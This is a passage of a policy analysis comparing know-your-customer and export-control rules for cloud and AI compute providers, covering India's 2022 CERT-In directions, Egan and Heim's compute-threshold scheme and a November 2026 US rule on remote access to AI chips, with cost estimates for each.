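India offers a real case to set beside these predictions. The rules that make cloud providers there validate customers' names, addresses and contact details, CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022), date from 28 April 2022 and also cover data centers, virtual-server providers and VPN companies. Besides those details, providers had to record:

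- the dates of hire and the purpose of hiring the service
- the email address, IP address and time used at sign-up
- the IP addresses allotted to the customer
- the customer's "ownership pattern"

Providers had to keep this information for at least five years after the customer left. In several ways the directions required more than the American proposal, which applied mainly to foreigners, required two years of storage and did not require customers to say why they wanted a server. But the directions set no minimum stake above which a customer's owners had to be identified, and they did not specify which documents cloud providers should accept.

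Companies had 60 days to comply. CERT-In's *Extension of timelines for enforcement of Cyber Security Directions* (2022), issued the day before that period ended, gave micro, small and medium-sized firms until 25 September to comply, and gave all providers until the same date to build a system for validating names, addresses and telephone numbers. Even with the extension, providers had only five months from the first announcement, whereas the American department planned to allow a year. The Quint reported that those who failed to comply risked up to a year in prison, a fine of up to 100,000 rupees (about $1,300 at the time), or both.

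### Who withdrew and who complied

VPN companies began removing their servers from India within weeks of being ordered to collect and store user data. ExpressVPN announced its removal on 2 June 2022, and Surfshark followed on 7 June, according to MediaNama (2022). NordVPN chose 26 June as the closing date for its Indian servers, according to its article *India orders VPN companies to collect and store user data* (2022). The company explained that many VPN services promise to keep no records of their users and build their servers accordingly, so complying would mean changing both the technology and the promise. Proton VPN and Hide.me also removed their servers.

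The companies removed their servers from India but continued to serve customers there. ExpressVPN told users in India that they could still get Indian IP addresses by connecting to servers in other countries, according to The Record's *ExpressVPN pulls servers out of India over cybersecurity law* (2022).

Demand for VPNs was still strong four years later. When India temporarily blocked the messaging app Telegram in June 2026, daily downloads of the main VPN apps rose from 139,000 to 208,000, according to Kanchwala's *VPN Downloads Surge In India As Government Restricts Telegram*. Downloads of NordVPN from Apple's store rose by 41 percent, and downloads of ExpressVPN from Google's rose by 31 percent, according to Сизов's *Заборона Telegram в Індії викликає ажіотаж навколо VPN* (2026).

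Most cloud companies stayed in India. AWS and the Indian company E2E Networks complied with the rules. So did NeevCloud, another Indian company, according to its *Customer Validation Process for Indian Customers*. In March 2026, DigitalOcean still had a data center in Bangalore and described its Indian team as a core part of its global business.

VPN companies had more reason than cloud providers to leave India rather than comply with the directions. A VPN company sells privacy, which the directions would have damaged, and it can make a server in another country appear to be in India. A cloud provider already knows who pays it, and its customers often want their data stored near their own users.

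### Enforcement since 2022

CERT-In kept sending compliance notices to VPN providers between 2023 and 2025, according to The Tribune's *Tunneling through restrictions*. In January 2025, the Indian government appears to have had Apple and Google remove more than six VPN apps from their stores, including Hide.me and Cloudflare's 1.1.1.1, reportedly for breaking information technology law (Republic World, *Government Reportedly Bans Several VPN Apps From Play Store, App Store*, 2025). In April 2026, the government ordered VPN providers to block banned gambling and prediction-market sites, according to Vatsa's *Will VPNs Be Banned In India* (2026).

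By July 2026, Indian officials had conceded that the 2022 directions had not worked on VPN companies. One said they had "simply refused to comply". TechRadar's *India weighs stricter VPN regulations to stop users from bypassing internet blocks* reports that the government was drafting a law that could require foreign VPN companies to open Indian offices and appoint compliance officers, with possible prison terms for local staff. The government's aims now go beyond identifying customers, as it wanted the law partly because Indians were using VPNs to reach sites it had blocked.

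### How far the Indian case applies to the United States

In India, large and small providers of ordinary cloud services have run identity checks and stayed in business. It is unclear how many customers they lost, because none of them has published its sign-ups before and after the checks began. A provider in a growing market can lose applicants to friction and still expand.

India is also a poor test of whether these rules drive customers to foreign competitors. AWS and its local rival E2E Networks both have to check Indian customers, so neither gains an advantage. Under the American proposal, a customer in Jakarta could have chosen between an American provider that had to verify them and a Singaporean one that did not.

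Indian customers are probably easier to check than foreign ones. E2E Networks wrote that validation through Aadhaar was faster and removed manual errors. According to its *International Customer Validation Process FAQs*, it has asked foreign individuals for a copy of an identity document and proof of address, such as a recent utility bill. American providers would have had to check mostly foreigners, many of them from countries with no electronic identity system that an American company can use. These customers would probably abandon sign-up at a higher rate than Indians who only have to type in a number and a code.

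The VPN companies' exit is more relevant, if the department meant its "proxy services" to include VPNs. The proposal would have required providers to log each access to a foreign customer's account, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep no records. An American VPN company could not have avoided this requirement by moving its servers, because the proposal applied to providers by nationality, wherever their servers were.

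NordVPN is registered in Panama, according to 9to5Mac (2022), so under know-your-customer rules it would have counted as a foreign customer of any American company whose servers it rented, and perhaps as a foreign reseller required to identify its own users. To avoid the rules, it could have rented servers in Canada instead and kept selling to the same people. The American data center would have lost the rent, and American investigators would have lost a supplier they could compel to produce records.

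## Checking only customers who rent large amounts of computing power

The 2024 proposal covered every foreign customer, including a student renting a $5 server, and much of its cost came from covering so many customers. A rule can instead require checks only on customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power. The Commerce Department used this approach, for a different purpose, in a rule on remote access to AI chips that took effect on 19 November 2026.

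### How a threshold changes the cost

Suppose a large provider gains 100,000 foreign customers a year, 50 of whom spend at least $17 million each. Automated checks on all 100,000 would cost $345,000, at the earlier figure of $3.45 each. Reviewing only the 50 largest would cost about half as much, $175,000, even at $3,500 each, which is near the top of what most corporate banks told Fenergo they spend on a client. Those 50 customers would pay the provider at least $850 million, so the reviews would cost about 0.02 percent of that revenue.

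A threshold also avoids most of the set-up cost. Customers this large negotiate with a sales team, so an employee can ask for their registration papers by email and a lawyer can read them. The provider doesn't have to rebuild its sign-up page to accept passports, and a small web host has no customers of this size to check. Few buyers would abandon the purchase because of the delay from checking, since a contract for tens of millions of dollars already takes time to negotiate.

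Turning a customer away is still expensive. At a 40 percent margin, a provider that loses a $17 million contract loses $6.8 million, about the cost of 1,900 of the $3,500 reviews. Identifying large customers under a threshold rule is cheap, but the rule can become expensive if it also restricts whom providers may serve.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Three months before the department published its proposal, Egan and Heim (2023) argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* for checking only customers above a threshold of computing power. They wanted the government to know who was developing the most capable AI models. They also wanted to close a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent advanced American chips over the internet when they could not buy them.

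Egan and Heim proposed a threshold based on a customer's total number of arithmetic operations, initially set at the level used to train leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4. Common estimates put that level at about 2 × 10^25 operations. Providers could track each customer's total from billing records. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and a provider would cut off any customer who reached it without having passed the checks.

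Egan and Heim expected the burden to be low because only a handful of models had used enough computing power to reach the threshold, and the few American providers able to supply that much, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon, could afford the work. Advanced chips were also scarce, so customers who needed thousands of them had to ask in advance. Egan and Heim thought providers might already run something like a KYC check on these customers to make sure they would pay. They also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less than the threshold and nearly all the rest go well past it.

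The argument is plausible, but Egan and Heim did not estimate the cost, and the number of models soon grew from a handful to dozens. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations, which is half the number estimated for GPT-4. Egan and Heim expected this kind of growth and wanted the government to review the threshold regularly. More efficient training methods might justify lowering it, while better defenses against dangerous AI might justify raising it.

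These checks would have been more thorough than those in the 2024 proposal. A provider might collect a company's registration details and lists of its directors and board members. For key personnel and every beneficial owner, it might also collect the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number, which the department later left out of its list. The provider would ask what the computing was for, look into anyone the customer sublet the computing power to, and watch for use that did not match the stated purpose. It would report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their funding was unclear or they exchanged large amounts of data with a country of concern.

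If all this took a manager a month, it would cost about $18,900 per customer at the department's wage rate. That is under 0.04 percent of the $50 million that Egan and Heim gave as the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

### Objections to the low-burden claim

Egan and Heim raised several of the main objections themselves, including the difficulty of deciding which computing to count. They noted that developers run many trials before the final training run, so a project may use two to four times as much computing as that run alone. If a provider counts everything on a customer's bill, a company whose final run uses only a third of the threshold amount could have to undergo the checks. Counting only the final run would avoid this, but the provider cannot see which run is final.

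Customers may also hide behind shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that the American register of company owners, then about to open, would make this harder. FinCEN has since exempted almost all companies from it, so providers would have to trace more of the owners themselves. Egan and Heim also suggested that government investigators carry out spot checks, which would be feasible with only a few dozen large customers to check.

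Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Most of that spending has no counterpart in a scheme covering a few dozen cloud customers, but the history of bank reporting suggests that strong enforcement could still raise costs. Few banks complied with the reporting rules of the early 1970s until the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, after which the number of reports rose sharply. A cloud provider facing large penalties would probably check and report more customers than the threshold required.

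Large customers might move to providers in countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim thought this would weaken the American industry over time, and they wanted other governments to adopt matching rules. Large AI developers are less likely to leave than someone renting a $5 server, because they have few foreign suppliers to choose from.

Egan and Heim opposed barring Chinese customers altogether, as a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have done. They argued that a ban would cost American providers market share and encourage China to build its own capacity. A provider can also cut off access to a rented chip at any time, which is impossible once a chip has been shipped abroad. They preferred to restrict large-scale computing only for companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations that need a license to receive certain American goods. The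 department later chose a much broader restriction.

### Export controls before November 2026

For years, American export controls applied to shipping chips but not to renting them out. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to its export regulations, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). From October 2022, the bureau restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a data center in a country such as Japan.

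The bureau first dealt with this through guidance, which set no size threshold. In May 2025, it published a list of warning signs for companies that sell advanced chips, such as a data center that could not show it had enough electricity and cooling to run the chips it had ordered. It advised sellers to check when a new customer was founded, who owned it and where its parent company was headquartered. It also warned cloud providers that they might need a license if they knew a customer from China or another arms-embargoed country would train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

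The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) allowed buyers in China to get certain chips if, among other conditions, they had "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access.

Chip sellers also had to look beyond the delivery address, because the licensing requirement applies to companies headquartered in China and other listed countries wherever they operate, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The law firm advised exporters to check who ultimately owned each buyer. In February, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) told data centers that risk-based due diligence was in effect a condition of getting controlled chips. A well-run data center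 had therefore already started some of the work that the November rule requires, which reduces the rule's marginal cost.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the department explicit power to require licenses for using controlled technology remotely, not just for shipping it. If the bill has not become law when that Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

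### What the 2026 rule requires

The November rule works without such a law because it attaches the license requirement to the chips. As the Bureau of Industry and Security explains it, a company needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced AI chips if it has "knowledge" that they are going to a data center that provides a "significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Country Group D:5 consists of the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran, North Korea and about twenty others. The export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

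"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement covers servers built abroad with American chips. Export rules often exempt foreign products when American content makes up only a small share of their value, but the bureau allowed no such exemption here.

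As in the 2024 proposal, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a chip seller cannot avoid liability by not asking about a data center's customers. But the test is what the seller knew at the time of the transaction, so a seller that asked sensible questions and got believable answers should not be liable if the data center takes on a large Chinese customer two years later.

In that case, the duty passes to the data center's owner or operator. If the data center imported chips to serve other customers and later starts providing significant computing to companies from the listed countries, the owner or operator needs a license for the new use. The bureau in effect treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, even though they haven't moved. This part of the rule comes closest to a KYC duty for cloud providers, because an operator has to keep track of its customers for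 as long as it has the chips.

The bureau will review license applications case by case. It exempted "commercial recommender systems", which choose which products or posts people see on shopping sites and social media, because it does not consider them the same threat to national security.

Data centers that were already serving such companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". They must have the license by then, not just have applied for it, so they depend on how quickly the bureau decides.

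The bureau issued the rule without asking for comments first. The text runs to 132 pages, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, and it took effect three days after its release. Industry could argue about the cost of the 2024 proposal before it bound anyone, but comments on this rule are due by 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. Even if the bureau accepts some of the criticism, it may not change the rule before the 90 days run out.

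### What 12 million TPP amounts to

A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For the H100, at the earlier figure of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the sum is:

*TPP of an H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800*

*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips*

At 8 bits, the chip is twice as fast but works with numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same. Renting 760 H100s for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour costs about $17 million. A customer renting newer chips that are twice as fast would reach the threshold with about 380.

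The threshold is lower than those usually discussed for reports on AI training. At 40 percent utilization, 760 H100s perform slightly less than 10^25 operations in a year, so they would need more than ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, the general threshold in President Biden's AI order. The bureau says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, and running a model for many users can also take many chips.

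TPP also measures how fast chips can compute rather than how much computation they have done. A customer who rents 1,000 H100s for a day pays about $60,000 and performs roughly 3 × 10^22 operations, far too few to fall under Egan and Heim's scheme, but has access to 15.8 million TPP during the rental. Unless the bureau interprets "significant" as requiring a minimum rental period, a data center would have to look at short rentals as well as year-long contracts.

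### What a data center has to find out

An operator has to establish where each customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, how much computing all the relevant customers use together, and whether anyone resells it. This may take minutes for a listed company with a well-known parent, but could take days for a private company with several layers of holding companies, for the same reasons that make beneficial owners hard to trace.

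The headquarters test is narrower than the beneficial-owner test in the 2024 proposal, because the operator needs to know only where one parent company is located, not the identity of everyone with a 25 percent stake. But operators must also perform "robust due diligence", including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. If a Chinese investor owns 30 percent of a French company, the ultimate parent may still be French, in which case the license requirement would not apply. The operator would still have to know about the stake and be able to explain why it did not trigger the requirement.

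The threshold also appears to apply to the total used by all customers from the listed countries, not to each one separately. For example, if an operator in Osaka rented 500 H100s to the Paris subsidiary of a Shenzhen company and 300 to a firm in Hong Kong, neither customer would reach 12 million TPP, but together they would have about 12.7 million. The legal summaries leave some doubt, because Wiley describes computing provided to "an entity" while Morrison Foerster refers to companies in the plural. A cautious operator would count all these customers together.

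Because customers are combined in this way, an operator cannot ignore the small ones, but it can save work by checking the largest first. Suppose the Osaka data center has 5,000 H100s. Thirty customers rent 4,400 of them, and 200 small customers share the other 600. If none of the thirty has a parent in a listed country, the total cannot exceed the threshold of 760, even if all the small customers have such parents. If one of the thirty is a Chinese company with 200 chips, the small customers could bring the total to 800, so the operator has to check enough of them to rule out a total above 760.

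The same calculation applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H100s to Chinese companies together exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider serving customers from the listed countries on separate systems. That would make the total easier to measure, but the operator could not move the separate capacity to other customers when demand changed.

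A Chinese developer might evade the rule by renting 750 chips at each of ten unconnected data centers, staying below the threshold at every one. Its 7,500 chips would be enough for a run of nearly 10^26 operations in a year. But as Egan and Heim pointed out, developers want their chips in one large cluster because training needs very fast connections between them. Connecting the ten sites well enough to train one model might make them linked data centers, though an operator would have trouble detecting this if each site belonged to a different company.

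The rule also covers indirect access, so resale counts. If the Osaka operator rents 1,000 chips to a reseller in Seoul, it needs to know how many go to companies from the listed countries. Resellers keep their client lists private, but the operator can calculate its total without names. The reseller could certify that such clients use no more than, for example, 200 chips in total, and promise to warn the operator before they use more. If the operator had reason to doubt the certificate, it would have to ask for more information.

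The hardest question may be whether a customer's use is exempt. A Chinese online retailer can rent 2,000 chips to recommend products, but if it uses them to train a language model, the data center needs a license. Providers cannot normally see what their customers run, so they would have to rely on the customer's word and on usage patterns. A customer could also switch between the two uses without renting more chips.

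### Who pays for the checks

The Osaka operator could probably review its thirty large customers for a small fraction of its revenue. If each review takes a manager three days and a lawyer four hours, one would cost about $3,500 at the department's wage rates, and all thirty about $104,000. The operator's 5,000 chips bring in about $110 million a year if fully rented, so the reviews would cost about 0.1 percent of revenue. A license application that occupied a lawyer for two weeks would add about $12,600.

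Losing a customer would be far more expensive. If the operator could not get a license and had to stop renting 800 chips to Chinese companies, it would lose $17.5 million a year in revenue, or $7 million at a 40 percent margin. It could recover much of this by renting the chips to someone else, which is easier when chips are scarce. A data center built mainly to serve Chinese companies could go out of business if it were refused a license.

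Most of these costs fall outside the United States. The 2024 proposal put its duties on American providers, while the November rule mainly affects foreign data centers and the companies that supply them with chips. If the department estimated the November rule's cost as it did in 2024, leaving out the costs to foreign resellers, it would miss a large part of the total. American companies would still pay to check their own buyers and to run checks at their overseas data centers, and they would lose some chip sales.

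American cloud companies may also gain. The rule separately requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that chips will end up elsewhere. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. An American provider could therefore expand in Singapore without a license, while a local competitor would need one for the same chips. ITIF feared that the 2024 proposal would give foreign providers an advantage over American ones, but in these five countries the new rule favors American providers.

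Early legal commentary has focused on the rule's reach. Morrison Foerster wrote that some of the rule's changes were unexpected and would have major implications for many industries. It named the threshold and the way data centers must add up their computing as key subjects for comments. It also objected that the bureau had made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. If those assertions are correct, some operators may face liability for arrangements they had thought lawful. Wiley reads the rule as keeping part of the bureau's old position on cloud computing but narrowing it considerably.

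### Why a threshold would miss most hackers

The two rules have different aims. The 2024 proposal was meant mainly to help investigators trace foreign hackers who rent American servers. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, which the bureau then issued, to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions through data centers in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the government's official term for AI under a recent executive order.)

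A size threshold suits the second aim because nobody can train a leading AI model on a few cheap servers. It doesn't suit the first because an attack on a hospital may need only one. The $17 million that rents 760 H100s for a year would rent about 277,000 servers at $5 a month each for the same period. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers would also exempt almost every hacker, and lowering it enough to catch hackers would bring back the costs of the 2024 proposal.

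The rules also cover different places. The 2024 proposal applied to American providers but not to their foreign subsidiaries, while the November rule applies to chips that leave the United States or are put to a different use abroad. The next table shows how each would apply to four customers.

| Customer | 2024 proposal | Egan and Heim's scheme | 2026 remote-access rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual in São Paulo renting a $5 server from an American provider | Identity check | No check | No check |
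| French laboratory renting 32,500 H100s in Virginia for 90 days | Identity check and probably a training report | Full review | Probably no check |
| Paris subsidiary of a Shenzhen company renting 800 H100s in Virginia | Identity check and possibly a training report | No check until it nears the threshold, after about two years | Probably no check |
| The same subsidiary renting 800 H100s from a Japanese company in Osaka | No check | No check | Headquarters check and license |

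The rule in the third row may not cover data centers in the United States. Its text mentions data centers "wherever located", but its summary refers to overseas ones, and chips that stay in Virginia are neither exported nor transferred abroad. A supplier might therefore need a license to rent a Chinese company chips in Japan but not chips in the United States. American officials could investigate a data center in Virginia more easily, but only if someone there had recorded who the customer was, and no federal rule yet requires cloud providers in general to do that.

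Egan and Heim suggested combining the approaches, with "light touch" checks for all customers and thorough ones above the threshold. This would serve both aims, and the thorough checks would add little to the total cost. However, every small host would still have to pay for a new sign-up system to collect, verify and store its foreign customers' details.
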